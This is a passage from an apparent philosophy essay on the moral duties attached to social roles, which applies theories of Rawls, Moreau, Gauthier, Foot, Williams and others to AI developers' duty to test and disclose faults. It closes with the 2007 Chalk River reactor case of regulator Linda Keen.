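Hardimon's defenders can answer that goodness alone does not explain why a duty belongs to one person and not another, since most people have no duties from most of the good roles in the world. Sciaraffa develops a related view, on which people who identify with their roles achieve meaning and self-determination by keeping the duties, so the duties are part of their own good rather than an alien imposition. Mullins (2019), in *Rights, Roles, and Interests*, adds a premise that helps with the Inquisitor case: how much a role contributes to its holder's good depends partly on what it does for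 others. This premise does not by itself establish a moral duty. To do that, Sciaraffa combines identification with fair play, one of the outside sources that Simmons already accepts.

### The purpose of the institution

In 2007 Linda Keen, the head of Canada's nuclear safety regulator, refused to let a reactor restart until its cooling pumps had earthquake-safe emergency generators. The reactor made isotopes for medical scans and cancer treatment, and hospitals were running short of them. Keen argued that her commission existed to keep Canadians safe by regulating nuclear facilities and had no authority to consider the isotope shortage. Russell (2025), in *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering*, thinks she was right.

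Keen inferred her duties from the purpose of her office. A general account of role duties based on this reasoning needs three premises. The first is that the institution does something worthwhile, the second is that it can do so only if the people in a certain role act in a certain way, and the third is that people ought to do their part in worthwhile institutions. Without the third premise, the account could explain what makes someone a good lookout for a gang of burglars, but it would not give anyone a duty to keep watch. John Rawls defended a version of this premise, which *Special Ties and Natural Duties* summarises. He held that everyone has a natural duty to do their part in the basic structure of their society if it is just, or as just as one can reasonably expect, whether or not they have agreed to.

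Moreau, in *Morality and Institutional Role Obligations*, objects that this misidentifies whom many duties are owed to. If an officer must protect her soldiers because the army needs her to, she owes the duty primarily to the army and only derivatively to the soldiers. The duty would also seem to lapse whenever the army could do without her protection of them. A defender can reply that an officer who leaves her part to others free-rides on their efforts, but then she owes the duty to those others, and still only derivatively to the soldiers.

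*All Together Now* raises a different difficulty: many roles have no single purpose. The role of spouse, for example, is valuable in some ways and objectionable in others, and some of a spouse's duties may be unrelated to any purpose the role has. Keen could reason from purpose because the law had given her office a narrow purpose.

### Conventionalism

The positive view in *All Together Now* is conventionalism, which combines three claims:

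1. **Moral necessity.** People need a web of social institutions to obtain important goods, and institutions cannot exist without roles that have norms attached.
2. **Moral efficiency.** A norm is acceptable if following it does not, in the typical case, violate overriding moral considerations, for example by exploiting people or shutting them out of the benefits of cooperation.
3. **Presumptive legitimacy.** Every norm that passes this test is a moral duty, though other considerations can outweigh it. A norm that fails has no moral force at all.

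The argument for role duties resembles the way people justify laws. If a society needs some legal system and has a tolerably just one, a particular law can bind citizens even though the society could have managed without that law. Similarly, a man who visits a friend in hospital "because I'm his friend" doesn't need a deeper principle to justify the visit.

The second claim is meant to rule out a duty to do whatever custom demands, which this view might otherwise seem to imply. Slaves have no reason to obey their owners, and citizens have none to abide by Jim Crow laws, because these norms are morally offensive in ordinary cases, not just rare ones.

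With that safeguard, conventionalism is closer to Simmons's view than it first appears. Society's need for institutions is a moral consideration from outside any particular role, and conventionalists use a general moral theory to judge which norms are acceptable. The two views differ mostly over the burden of proof. If neighbours have a custom of lending each other sugar, a conventionalist presumes that it creates a small duty unless someone shows that the custom is objectionable, while Simmons presumes that it creates none until someone finds a promise, a benefit or a general duty behind it. The conventionalist's presumption is more convincing for norms that an institution could hardly do without than for norms that are merely harmless.

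### Power over other people

Moreau thinks that no single account covers all role duties. Some roles organise a duty that people already have. A tax system, for instance, sets how much citizens pay towards helping others, which they ought to do in some form anyway. Simmons could agree with that.

Moreau's example of a commanding officer is harder to fit into his scheme. The officer alone knows the details of the mission, the terrain and the enemy's readiness, and her soldiers must obey her. Moreau argues that this gives the officer a duty of care greater than anyone owes a stranger, and that she cannot pass it to someone better placed to protect them. The duty doesn't depend on whether the army is just. If the officer decides the war is wrong and stops fighting, she still has to guide her soldiers to safety, leave them what supplies she can and explain her decision.

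Simmons might reply that everyone has a general duty to take care of people in their power, and that the army, like typhoid, matters only because it puts people in someone else's power. He and Moreau would then disagree about whether the institution helps ground the duty or is only part of how it arose. They could still agree that the officer has the duty because of her power over the soldiers.

Moreau's other, more speculative proposal is that stories can create duties by defining how people stand towards one another. Métis hunters in Canada ask an animal's permission before killing it and promise to waste none of it, because in their stories animals are their equals. Moreau concedes that she may have little more to say to a reader who finds this magical.

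### The problem of bad roles

Any view on which institutions help to create duties must avoid implying that a Gestapo leader is bound by the duties of his role. An example in *All Together Now* suggests that we should examine the norms attached to a role one at a time, because judging the role as a whole seems too crude. A guard at a slave-labour camp has an evil role in an evil institution, yet he plausibly has a duty, as a guard, to alert a medic when a prisoner falls ill. A cook in the same camp might have to help in another way.

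Moreau would examine a role's duties together, because duties that are each minor can jointly take over a person's life. She applies her condition of equal respect for everyone's life to the whole set, but admits that she does not know exactly how much the duties can demand before they violate it. The limit has to allow for parents and members of religious orders, who make very large sacrifices for others and may be right to think they must.

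On some theories, people's reasons for action come from the social practices they take part in. *Knowing Better, Reasoning Together* (Dular, 2017) asks whether such theories can rule out oppressive practices. Kenneth Walden's theory requires a practice to be stable. He argues that wicked societies are unstable, as the segregated American South became after scholars undermined its claims about race. Dular replies that nothing guaranteed such scholarship, and that an oppressive ideology need not rest on factual claims. It might consist of the belief that those in power ought to stay there. Kate Manne's theory requires a practice to promote human flourishing, but on Dular's reading a practice could do this overall while a minority suffered.

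Dular's own solution is to idealise the practice by supposing that every position within it has equal power to determine how it distributes rights, responsibilities and power. On this view, only practices in this idealised form give people reasons. Slavery would not survive the change, since slaves with an equal say would abolish it.

This rules out the clearest cases of oppression, but it doesn't settle who holds a position in a practice and who is merely affected by it. A follower of Simmons could add that the duties now bind because of equality, which is a principle from outside the practice.

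### Is "AI developer" a role of the right kind?

A company can become an AI developer without a licence, and developers have neither an agreed purpose nor a settled code. Mullins reports the philosopher G.A. Cohen's remark that it sounds paradoxical to say that Sir William is chancellor of the exchequer but has no duty to prepare a budget. The claim that a company is an AI developer but has no duty to test its models before release may well be false, but it does not sound paradoxical, because the meaning of "AI developer" does not yet rule it out.

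Conventionalism requires a working convention. *All Together Now* says that conventions normally exist only where people can tell whether others are complying and where the circumstances are common enough for people to form expectations. For example, the Azande, a people of central Africa, identified supposed witches by giving poison to an animal and asking about each suspect in turn. The custom could last, even though nobody could observe witchcraft itself, because everyone could see whether the animal died.

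A norm that developers should run safety tests before release and publish the results could meet both conditions. Outsiders can see whether a company has published a report, and companies release models often. A norm that developers should release only safe models would probably fail the first condition, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a model is safe. A danger that no earlier model has posed is too unusual for custom to cover, though legislators could write a rule for it in advance.

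At present, then, conventionalism supports at most a duty to do some testing and report it. Leading developers regularly publish safety frameworks, but the low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave them suggest that the shared standard is still low. Dular describes how norms and conduct shape each other, as happened when more mothers took jobs and parents no longer had to provide all the childcare themselves. If enough developers tested thoroughly and came to expect it of one another, thorough testing could likewise become part of the role, though the first developers to do it would need a reason other than convention.

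Consent clearly explains why some companies have binding duties. Those that joined the White House commitments promised, among other things, to test their systems before release. A start-up that signed nothing has made no such promise, and entering the business does not amount to making one. A licence would secure that promise if applicants had to agree to specified tests.

Fair play creates hardly any duties so far, because it presupposes a joint scheme of restraint. The leading developers have only separate policies, which make allowances for careless competitors. If developers did accept common rules and all gained public trust as a result, a developer that skipped its tests would be treating the others unfairly, but fair play would not explain any wrong done to patients.

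On Hardimon's view, much depends on how the people who run a company understand its role. An executive who thinks her company should bring a powerful technology into use without injuring anyone would accept testing as part of the job. Another might reflect just as sincerely, see the company's role as selling software, and accept only the tests that customers will pay for.

The purpose of the role is equally disputed, but on either description the developer of the drug-checking tool should test for the fault, because even a company that exists only to sell software has to find out whether its product works. The two descriptions imply different duties when the danger is to people who are not customers, such as the victims of someone who uses a model to build a weapon. A legislature could settle the question by giving developers a public purpose, as Canadian law did for the nuclear regulator,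 although a private company would keep its owners' purposes too.

Moreau's argument from power does not depend on a licence, agreed purpose or code, and it is the best role-based argument for a duty to test now. The developer decides whether to release the model, and knows things about it that the hospital and its patients cannot easily discover. The comparison with an officer is imperfect, because a hospital does not have to obey a developer and can refuse to buy the model. A patient whose records the model summarises may have no such choice. The duty should therefore be strongest where other people can neither check the model nor avoid its effects. Dular's test also supports this duty, provided that patients count as holding a position in the practice, because patients with an equal say over the rules would hardly agree to let developers release untested medical tools.

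Simmons can reach a similar result without relying on the role. Anyone who is about to release something that could injure others should take reasonable care to find out whether it will. This duty applies to a hobbyist with a powerful model as much as to a large company, so it is a general duty, though developers often have to act on it.

Neither power nor the general duty of care determines how many tests are enough. Moreau's point about taxation applies here, because a shared code could make a vague duty of care definite, much as tax law specifies what citizens must contribute. A developer that ignored a sensible code would then have to show that it had taken as much care in some other way. Without a code, the developer still has to use its judgement. In the hospital case, it ought to find out before release whether the fault appears with real records, even though no code specifies how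 many to check.

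## Do role duties give reasons that self-interest does not?

A developer might test its drug-checking tool on real records because the tool could injure patients, or only because a lawsuit would be expensive. If self-interest always led developers to do what their role requires, it would make little practical difference whether they also had a duty to do it.

### The business case for safety

A company that sells a dangerous product can lose customers, pay damages and provoke new regulation. Spending on safety can also help a company recruit, as Amodei mentions, and the Joint Commission tells hospitals that they can keep consumer confidence by monitoring their AI tools.

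The economist Milton Friedman accepted such spending in his 1970 essay *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*. He wrote that a company that improves the town where it operates may find it easier to hire good employees and may lose less to theft and sabotage. He objected only to calling this social responsibility. But he also wanted managers to follow the law and ethical custom, and to compete without deception or fraud. So even a well-known advocate of profit limited how far companies could hide faults, regardless of how profitable hiding them would be.

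The philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive that sort of limit from self-interest. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compares two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser takes whatever option is best for itself at each moment, so it breaks an agreement whenever doing so benefits it. A constrained maximiser keeps agreements that benefit everyone involved if it expects the others to keep them. Gauthier argues that constrained maximisers do better overall, because people who recognise a straightforward maximiser exclude it from their agreements.

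Suppose two software companies agree to warn each other about faults in components that both use. Each gets a payoff of 2/3 if both warn and 1/3 if neither does. If only one warns, it gets 0 and the other gets 1. If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximisers would get 2/3 from one another, while straightforward maximisers would never get more than 1/3.

In practice companies can read each other only partly. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that one of them trusts a straightforward maximiser and gets nothing. A constrained maximiser can then expect 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3, and a straightforward one can expect 1/3 + 2rq/3. Constraint pays better if

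p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/r

Successful recognition must be more than three times as likely as exploitation when half the population is constrained, and more than eleven times as likely when only a tenth is.

This gives companies a self-interested reason to become trustworthy, but the reason is only as strong as other people's ability to tell whether they are trustworthy, and companies can easily hide test results. It also applies only to dealings with those who have something to offer in return. Gauthier accepted that a morality of mutual benefit leaves out animals and people too severely disabled to contribute. In the hospital case, it gives the developer a reason to deal fairly with the hospital, which can take its business elsewhere, but not with the patients, who have nothing to withhold from the developer.

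### The price of disclosing a bad result

Suppose the developer finishes a test that confirms the fault. Disclosing the result would cause a delay that costs 40 million dollars. Concealing it would cost nothing unless someone found out, in which case damages and lost contracts would cost 500 million. The expected loss from concealment is the chance of discovery multiplied by 500 million.

| Chance of discovery | Expected loss from concealing | Cost of disclosing | Cheaper option |
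|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 million | 40 million | Conceal |
| 8% | 40 million | 40 million | Neither |
| 10% | 50 million | 40 million | Disclose |

Disclosing the fault is in the developer's interest only if the chance of discovery is above 8%, because 40 million is 8% of 500 million. A role duty to disclose applies whatever that chance is, since the hospital needs to know about the fault just as much when the developer has hidden it well.

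A defender of the business case can correct the figures. Disclosure might bring in 15 million in future business, which would reduce its net cost to 25 million and lower the chance of discovery above which it is cheaper than concealment to 5%. A legislature could instead lower that threshold to 2% by raising the cost of discovery to 2 billion. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost 500 million might disclose at 3% to be safe. Good regulation often works by bringing interest and duty closer together in this way. But as long as disclosure has a net cost, concealment will be cheaper when the chance of discovery is low enough.

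On the same figures, self-interest can also give the developer a reason to hide the result better, which a duty to disclose could never do. At a 10% chance of discovery, the developer would do better to disclose than to conceal. But if deleting logs and silencing staff would cut the chance to 2%, the expected loss from concealment would fall to 10 million, and the developer would do better to spend anything less than 30 million on the cover-up than to disclose.

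Gauthier might answer that a constrained maximiser would have agreed with the hospital to be candid, and would keep the agreement without calculating whether doing so served its interests. Critics reply that a disposition can be worth having even though some of the acts it leads to are against one's interests. If they are right, a purely self-interested developer that could break its word unnoticed would still have a reason to break it.

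The example shows that the two kinds of reason depend on different facts. The self-interested reason varies with the chance of discovery, while the duty may vary with other facts, such as how badly the fault could injure a patient. But the example does not prove that the duty is real. A company rule that every test report must have a blue cover would also apply whether the chance of discovery was 2% or 10%, and it would still be a silly reason to give up 40 million dollars.

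### Foot's comparison with etiquette

In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), Philippa Foot argued that moral rules are open to the same doubt. Kant had separated hypothetical imperatives, which tell people how to get what they want or what is good for them, from categorical imperatives, which apply regardless of what they want. Advice to take a certain train is hypothetical, so the adviser withdraws it if the traveller turns out to be going somewhere else. People don't withdraw a moral judgment when they learn that the person would rather not comply.

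But club rules work in the same way as moral judgments. Foot imagines a club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room. The secretary doesn't have to take this back if the member is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care what the club thinks of him. Etiquette likewise requires a third-person reply to a third-person invitation, even from someone who considers the rule nonsense. These rules apply regardless of what anyone wants, yet someone might be right to say he has no reason to follow them.

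Foot could find no good argument that morality is different. Someone who sees no reason to obey it is guilty of "villainy but not of inconsistency", and he need not be irrational either, because he may not be defeating any of his own purposes. Foot suspected that people feel unable to escape morality largely because they were taught it so strictly. On this view, a developer that conceals the fault when the chance of discovery is 2% may be wicked without reasoning badly.

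Foot mentions roles only in passing. A nurse says that she has to make her rounds at a certain time, and Foot thinks this is true only because the nurse accepts the role without question. The nurse can always withdraw her acceptance, and a developer could similarly leave the medical market. But withdrawal is a better reason for ignoring the hospital's timetable than for leaving a patient without the medicine he needs at noon today, and a developer that leaves the market after selling a faulty tool has not dealt with the fault.

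Foot's view leaves room for reasons beyond the business case. She held that people can care about the suffering of others for its own sake, and that someone who does has reason to help them whether or not it benefits him. She pointed to the citizens of Leningrad during the siege, who relied on each other's devotion to the city and did not seem troubled that they might not have shared it. So even on this view, a release manager who cares about patients has a reason to disclose that doesn't depend on self-interest, though a manager who cares nothing for them lacks that reason. Foot later abandoned this view, and in *Natural Goodness* (2001) she treated acting well as part of being rational.

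### Formal norms and norms with authority

Many philosophers now distinguish formal norms, which people can meet or break, from authoritative norms, which settle what people really ought to do. McPherson and Plunkett (2024), in *The Fragmentation of Authoritative Normativity*, give the example of Jacob, who writes rules for anyone who enters his treehouse. If one rule is to speak in rhyme, a visitor who speaks in prose has broken it, but hardly anyone would say that the visitor really ought to have rhymed.

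A role duty is by definition a moral requirement, so a sceptic can challenge it in two ways. She can deny that what people expect of developers is a moral requirement, which was the dispute between Simmons and his opponents. Or she can accept that it is one and deny that moral requirements have any more authority than Jacob's rules.

The second denial has an unpleasant consequence, which Wodak (2018) illustrates in *Mere formalities* with a real case. A pimp called Kevin beat a prostitute, Lois, with a pool cue because she had disobeyed him. He liked and respected her and knew that the beating was immoral, but the norms of his role required it. If no norm has authority over any other, we can say only that Kevin broke the rules of morality and that he would have broken the rules of pimping if he hadn't beaten her. Wodak thinks we should also be able to say that Kevin followed the wrong rules.

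Sceptics ask what it would mean for some rules to be the right ones. Morality required one thing of Kevin and his role required another. Suppose a third standard, what he ought to do "simpliciter", agrees with morality. Derek Baker asks why that standard should settle the conflict, since Kevin now has three sets of instructions instead of two. Calling the third one authoritative does not explain what it means for a standard to be authoritative.

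Wodak answers that merely formal norms are like fiction. Etiquette is not really normative in roughly the sense in which Sherlock Holmes is not really a detective. Enoch similarly compares a legal reason to an imaginary friend, who need not be a friend at all. These comparisons explain how merely formal norms differ from norms with authority, but we can't use them to determine which kind a particular role's norms are. Wodak leaves open whether morality has authority.

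McPherson earlier proposed explaining authority by its function in decisions. Someone might conclude that morality requires her to stay and help, but that the prudent choice is to take the money and run, and then ask what she ought to do, given all of this. McPherson thinks an authoritative norm is suited to settle that question, and does so by setting the standard for choosing non-arbitrarily.

The developer at a 2% chance of discovery is in this position. McPherson and Plunkett raise the possibility, without endorsing it, that several equally good accounts of authority give conflicting answers. They contrast this with the view, which Derek Parfit attributed to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, that a person always has sufficient reason to do either what is impartially best or what is best for herself. If that view is right and disclosure is impartially best, the developer could conceal the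 result without acting against reason. The patients could still complain that the developer had wronged them, because their complaint is about how it treated them, not how well it reasoned.

### Williams and the motives people already have

Bernard Williams offered a more general argument for doubting that duties give reasons to people who do not care about them. As Enoch describes this view in *New Waves in Metaethics* (2011), someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation, starting from her existing motivations (what Williams called her "subjective motivational set"), could motivate her to do it. Williams's best-known example is Henry James's character Owen Wingrave, whose family insists that he has a reason to join the army because his ancestors were soldiers, although he hates everything about military life. Williams thought that if nothing in Wingrave's motivations supported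 joining, the family's claim was false.

The view is less permissive than it seems, because sound deliberation can correct ignorance and confusion. On Williams's view, a developer that wants hospitals to trust it already has a reason to disclose the fault, even if it has not noticed that hiding the fault would betray that trust. So does a developer whose leaders sincerely want to keep patients safe. The hard case is a developer whose leaders would still not care about patients however well they deliberated.

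Williams relied on the idea that a reason must be able to explain someone's action. Julia Markovits, in a chapter of *New Waves in Metaethics*, gives counterexamples, including reasons that people would not have if they were fully rational. For example, a man with a bad temper may have reason to leave an argument early, although a perfectly rational man could safely stay. Markovits still defends a link between reasons and motives on other grounds. In *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, Brunero examines newer arguments for Williams's conclusion, such as an analogy with reasons for belief and an appeal to how people reason with one another, and finds none of them sufficient.

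Manne's *Not by Reasons Alone* (2011) defends a version of the view in which reasons come from objective values rather than desires, but a person has those reasons only if they care about the value in question. Manne accepts that some wicked people therefore lack moral reasons to reform, and adds that this is part of what makes them wicked. On this view, the indifferent developer would have no reason to disclose, but the hospital could still call it callous and refuse to deal with it.

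Williams's view doesn't support the claim that self-interest gives everyone reasons and morality does not, because it makes both kinds of reason depend on what a person cares about. Manne imagines a letter to an advice column from a poor painter, closely modelled on Van Gogh, who sincerely doesn't care about comfort, fame or money. On this view, his discomfort gives him no reason to find an ordinary job. Likewise, a company whose founders cared about their mission and not about profit would have no reason of its own to maximise profit.

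### Does holding the role supply a reason?

One reply to Foot and Williams starts from what a person is already doing. Christine Korsgaard and J. David Velleman hold that action has a built-in standard or aim, so anyone who acts at all has a reason to meet it. Velleman thinks the aim is to make sense to oneself. A parallel argument about roles holds that a person who works as an evaluator is already engaged in giving true accounts of systems, so she has a reason to give them. Charlotte Witt's theory of social roles encourages this thought. Richardson (2024) explains in *Social role normativity* that Witt compares roles to crafts such as carpentry, each with its own skills, techniques and expertise.

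Enoch objects that a standard built into an activity gives someone a reason only if they have a reason to engage in the activity. Checkmate is the aim of chess, but someone with no reason to play chess may have no reason to seek it. Enoch invents variants of chess, including one that a player can win only by giving checkmate in an even number of moves. Anyone in the early stages of an ordinary game is also playing this variant, but has no reason to try to win it.

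Enoch's objection was about agency. He imagined a "shmagent" who closely resembles an agent but lacks whatever is essential to agency, and does not care about lacking it. Roles are even more open to this objection, because people can leave them. An evaluator who learns that hiding results means she is not a real evaluator can ask why that should matter to her, and continue the same paid work under another title.

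Velleman replies that agents already care about the aim of action, since they would not be agents otherwise. Enoch finds this implausible even for games, because he can play chess with his daughter without caring who wins. He also thinks it misses the point, because a person who cares about something can still ask whether she should. Many evaluators care about accuracy, but they can still ask whether they have a reason to keep caring when a client offers more money for a vaguer report.

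*Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* answers Enoch differently. The paper argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. Roles can likewise give reasons to people who had no reason to take them on. A man who had no good reason to become a surgeon must still finish the operation he has started. This is a good answer to the objection that role duties bind only people who had a reason to take the role. But the surgeon's case is convincing mainly because a patient is lying open on the table, and that fact is not part of the definition of a surgeon.

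Identifying with a role does not fill the gap, although *Identification, Meaning, and the Normativity of Social Roles* treats it as a source of weighty reasons. The reason a devoted nurse has because she identifies with her work rests on her own good. By itself, it is therefore closer to a prudential reason than a moral one, and she loses it if she stops identifying with her work. A company that hides faults and identifies only with its growth would not have such a reason.

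### Promises and social norms

John Searle argued that people can create reasons that do not depend on their desires. In his example in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964), Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars." In suitable circumstances, saying this is making a promise, which places Jones under an obligation, so other things being equal he ought to pay. In *Rationality in Action* (2001), Searle imagines ordering and drinking a beer in a bar, then telling the waiter that he can find nothing in his motivations that gives him a reason to pay. This excuse is absurd because he already gave himself a reason to pay by ordering the beer.

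Searle held that assertions create commitments too, since anyone who states something becomes answerable for its truth. A developer that tells the hospital its tool passed every test has therefore given itself a reason to make sure that is true, whatever it wants later. Searle's argument covers false reassurance better than silence, because a developer that says nothing about the tests has made no such commitment.

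The usual objection is that Jones's obligation holds only within the practice of promising, much as a bishop must move diagonally only within chess. Someone could take part cynically and ask why the rules should matter to him. Searle's beer drinker seems to be in the wrong because the waiter brought the beer in good faith, not simply because of what the word "order" means. If so, his obligation rests largely on a general moral principle against taking advantage of people's trust.

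Southwood argues in *New Waves in Metaethics* that the purpose of norms such as wearing black to funerals is to give members of a group authority to demand things of each other and hold each other to account. He thinks these norms consist of judgments that people ground partly in a shared practice. Someone who holds such a norm, when asked why guests must wear black, will say at least in part that this is how people do things there. A group can hold a norm that most of its members secretly break. Southwood imagines Moldovans who all condemn urinating in swimming pools and all do it, each believing that nobody else does.

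If developers shared a norm of disclosing bad results, they could therefore demand disclosure of one another even when disclosing did not benefit the developer. But Southwood explicitly doesn't claim that practices justify the demands people base on them. Men in a sexist society, for example, may sincerely believe that women must bow to them because that is how things are done. Also, only members of the group have the authority to make these demands. He thinks an Oxford don passing the port the wrong way is at most the business of other dons, whereas a hidden fault in a medical tool is the business of patients.

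Criticism for breaking a group's norms can be fair without being moral criticism. In *Moralism and Realism in Theorizing Social Norms*, N. P. Adams describes crossing German streets against the light. He accepts that bystanders were entitled to rebuke him but doesn't think he wronged them. An evaluator who ignores her profession's usual format for reports may deserve a similar rebuke. If she leaves the drug-checking fault out of her report, she has done something worse, and it would be odd to explain what was wrong with it by saying "we don't do that here".

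Wells (2024), in *Just Doing My Job*, goes further than Southwood and argues that role norms give people genuine reasons because of what the norms contribute to working social practices, even when following them is morally wrong. Wells's examples include would-be whistleblowers and Javert, the police officer in *Les Misérables*. On this view, a role can give someone a reason that is neither moral nor based on self-interest. That would help explain why a conscientious evaluator feels torn about breaching confidentiality, but it makes role norms a less dependable support for disclosure, since the norm of confidentiality would also give the evaluator a reason not to disclose.

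### Force from ordinary moral duties

The simplest reply to the sceptic is that a role duty gets its authority from the moral considerations behind it, which might be a promise or the duty of care that comes with power over others. The developer should disclose the fault because people who cannot check the tool could take dangerous drugs, and the developer knows this and can warn them. This explanation doesn't depend on a desire to be a good developer, so Enoch's question about why one should care about the role matters much less. An executive who says she doesn't care about being a good developer has not given a reason to leave patients in danger.

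This reply also explains why the duty does not change when the chance of discovery passes 8%, because the patients are in the same danger whether that chance is 2% or 10%. It also distinguishes role norms that matter from mere formalities. A rule that evaluators must use a particular template has little justification beyond convenience, while a rule that they must report serious faults protects people who rely on their evaluations.

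The reply does not refute Foot or Williams. If morality gives no reasons to people who don't care about others, role duties give them none either. But the sceptic must then also say that morality gives such people no reason not to poison a well or rob a blind man, and few people who doubt that companies have duties mean to claim that. A business leader who accepts that she has reason not to injure people, even when she could get away with it, has accepted the kind of reason that a role duty involves, though she can still dispute what her company's role requires.

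### The duty, the motive and the statement

A developer's moral duty to disclose is easily confused with its actual reason for disclosing and with the reason it gives publicly. A company can have a duty that never comes up in its discussions, and its press office can say that duty motivated a decision its lawyers made on grounds of cost. Friedman had this last possibility in mind when he called talk of social responsibility "hypocritical window-dressing."

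Showing that a company has a duty to disclose a fault requires an argument about what patients can fairly expect. Finding out whether that duty influenced the company calls for different evidence, such as records of the decision or, better, cases in which disclosure cost the company money and concealment was safe. Outsiders rarely see such cases, because they would probably never have heard about a fault that the company could safely hide. They learn very little about a company's motives when it discloses a result that was going to leak anyway.

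A company's self-interested motives don't show that its supposed duty is a sham, as sceptics sometimes infer, because having a reason is different from acting on it. A drunken captain has a reason to steer away from the rocks even if he is thinking only about his next drink. When the chance of discovery is 10%, the developer has both a prudential and a moral reason to disclose. The threat of a lawsuit does not make the patients safer or weaken the moral reason.

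Motives do matter when people judge character. Kant's shopkeeper charges a child the fair price because a reputation for honesty is good for trade, and Foot agreed that a man who is honest only out of self-interest lacks the virtue of honesty. But the child still pays the fair price. Some relationships, such as friendship, require the right motive as well as the right act, so someone who visits a sick friend only to be seen doing it has failed as a friend. But a developer that warns the hospital only because it fears a lawsuit has still given the warning it owed.

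The hospital has a practical interest in the developer's motives, because they affect what the developer will do when nobody is checking. If the hospital believes the developer discloses faults only when concealment would cost more than disclosure, it should want inspections thorough enough to keep the chance of discovery above 8%.

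## What happens when a role duty conflicts with other moral reasons?

An inspector's duty can conflict with other people's urgent needs as well as her own interests. Linda Keen faced such a conflict when she refused to let a Canadian reactor restart during a shortage of medical isotopes. Russell uses her case to compare three models of how a role changes what someone ought to do. The role's duties might add reasons to weigh with all the others, replace ordinary morality, or exclude some reasons while leaving the rest.

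### The Chalk River reactor

In November 2007, the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) shut down its reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, for routine maintenance. The reactor was more than fifty years old and produced over half the world's medical isotopes. The licence required AECL to connect two cooling pumps to an emergency power supply that could survive an earthquake. That month, staff of Keen's regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, found that AECL had not done so. Keen told a parliamentary hearing on the case that AECL had told the commission at least three times that the system was in place (House of Commons Standing Committee on Natural Resources, *Evidence*, 2008).

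AECL itself kept the reactor shut, though Keen had said the commission would otherwise have ordered it to. According to the Federal Court of Canada's *Reasons for Judgment and Judgment* (2009), AECL proposed restarting with only one pump connected, dropped the idea, and revived it on 7 December. The commission replied that the plan would need a safety hearing, which it offered to hold within 24 hours of a complete application instead of the usual 60 days. AECL said it could supply the information by 13 December.

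Meanwhile the shortage grew. The health minister, Tony Clement, told the committee that about 30,000 Canadians had nuclear scans each week and that the country's isotope supply had fallen by an estimated 65%. His medical advisers thought a tenth of the affected patients faced life-and-death decisions. European suppliers could raise their output by only 10 to 15%.

Keen put the chance of a fuel failure with neither pump connected at one in a thousand, while the international standard was one in a million. She read the law as barring the commission from considering isotopes when it ruled on the reactor, but the commission did help hospitals by amending their licences in less than a day to let them use substitutes.

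On Saturday 8 December the natural resources minister, Gary Lunn, telephoned Keen and asked for an immediate hearing to approve a restart. She took this as an instruction about what to decide. Two days later the cabinet drew up a formal directive requiring the commission to take account of patients who depended on isotopes. Keen received it the next morning, and that afternoon the government introduced a bill to let AECL run the reactor for 120 days regardless of the licence conditions on the pumps. The bill became law on 12 December with the support of every party, and the reactor was running again by 19 December.

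Keen had told members of parliament that the bill was "without precedent" and would make AECL the regulator of its own reactor, according to Electricity Forum's *Ottawa to force reactor restart*. But she accepted Parliament's right to pass it. "Parliament is supreme, period," she told the committee in January, adding that elected representatives were the right people to choose between nuclear safety and isotopes.

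By then she had lost her post. Lunn had written to her on 27 December questioning whether she had the "fundamental good judgement" the job required. The cabinet removed her as president on 15 January, the night before she was due to testify. She remained an ordinary member of the commission until she resigned in September. The Federal Court of Canada dismissed her legal challenge in April 2009. In remarks recorded by openparliament.ca, Keen said the case had made clear that she served at the government's pleasure. The government could therefore lawfully dismiss her whether or not she had been right about the reactor.

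### Balancing

On the balancing model, a role only gives its holder additional reasons. She should weigh them together with all the reasons she has as a person and do whatever the total favours. David Luban, a philosopher of legal ethics whom Russell quotes, weighs a role duty by asking how much good the institution does and how badly it would suffer if the role-holder broke her duty on this occasion, then comparing that damage with the good that breaking the duty would achieve. Luban later treated role duties as presumptions that only particularly strong reasons can defeat.

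Russell assumes for the sake of argument that Parliament weighed the risks correctly and that restarting the reactor was the better option. He argues that the balancing model then implies that Keen should have approved the restart, and that she reasoned badly by refusing to weigh the shortage at all. Russell thinks she acted admirably, so he counts this against the model.

A defender of balancing has a better reply than Russell allows. Luban's method considers how much good Keen could have done by breaking her duty, which may not have been much. AECL did not expect to complete its application before 13 December, and Parliament acted on the 12th, so an emergency order from the commission would have saved a few days at most. Ministers and reactor operators would also have learned that they could change a safety ruling by telephoning the regulator. A balancer could reasonably conclude that Keen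 should have kept to her duty.

The calculation would still have been difficult. Keen gave no period for her one-in-a-thousand figure in her opening statement to the committee. If it was a yearly chance, the risk over 120 days was about one in three thousand, and presumably lower with one pump connected. Russell's deeper objection is that a regulator should not have to redo this calculation whenever a minister says the shortage has got worse. Governments set up independent safety regulators partly because other decision-makers tend to give safety too little weight, and a regulator who weighs every consideration loses that advantage.

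### Shielding

On the shielding model, ordinary morality determines whether a role is legitimate, meaning that its rules have a moral claim on the people in it even if the rules are imperfect. If the role is legitimate, its rules alone determine what its holder ought to do. Other moral reasons no longer apply, so they do not need to be outweighed. Tim Dare, who defends a view like this for lawyers, calls it "the indirect approach": morality justifies having a legal system, and the system's rules determine how the lawyer should act.

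Michael Quinlan, a senior British civil servant, imagined someone asking four people whether the prime minister is doing a good job. A cabinet minister must say yes, an opposition spokesman must say no, and a civil servant must decline to answer. Only a journalist can give a personal opinion, but Quinlan thought it silly to conclude that journalism is the most moral of the four professions.

This model makes Keen's case easy, since her rules required a safety assessment and she insisted on one. But it would make almost any case easy as long as the role was legitimate. Quinlan did not accept that, and held that people in every role must be honest and avoid causing gratuitous hurt. Russell objects that a shielding theorist cannot explain why these requirements still apply when others do not. The honesty requirement is also hard to reconcile with Quinlan's own example, in which a minister who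 privately thinks the prime minister is failing has to say otherwise.

### Raz's exclusionary reasons

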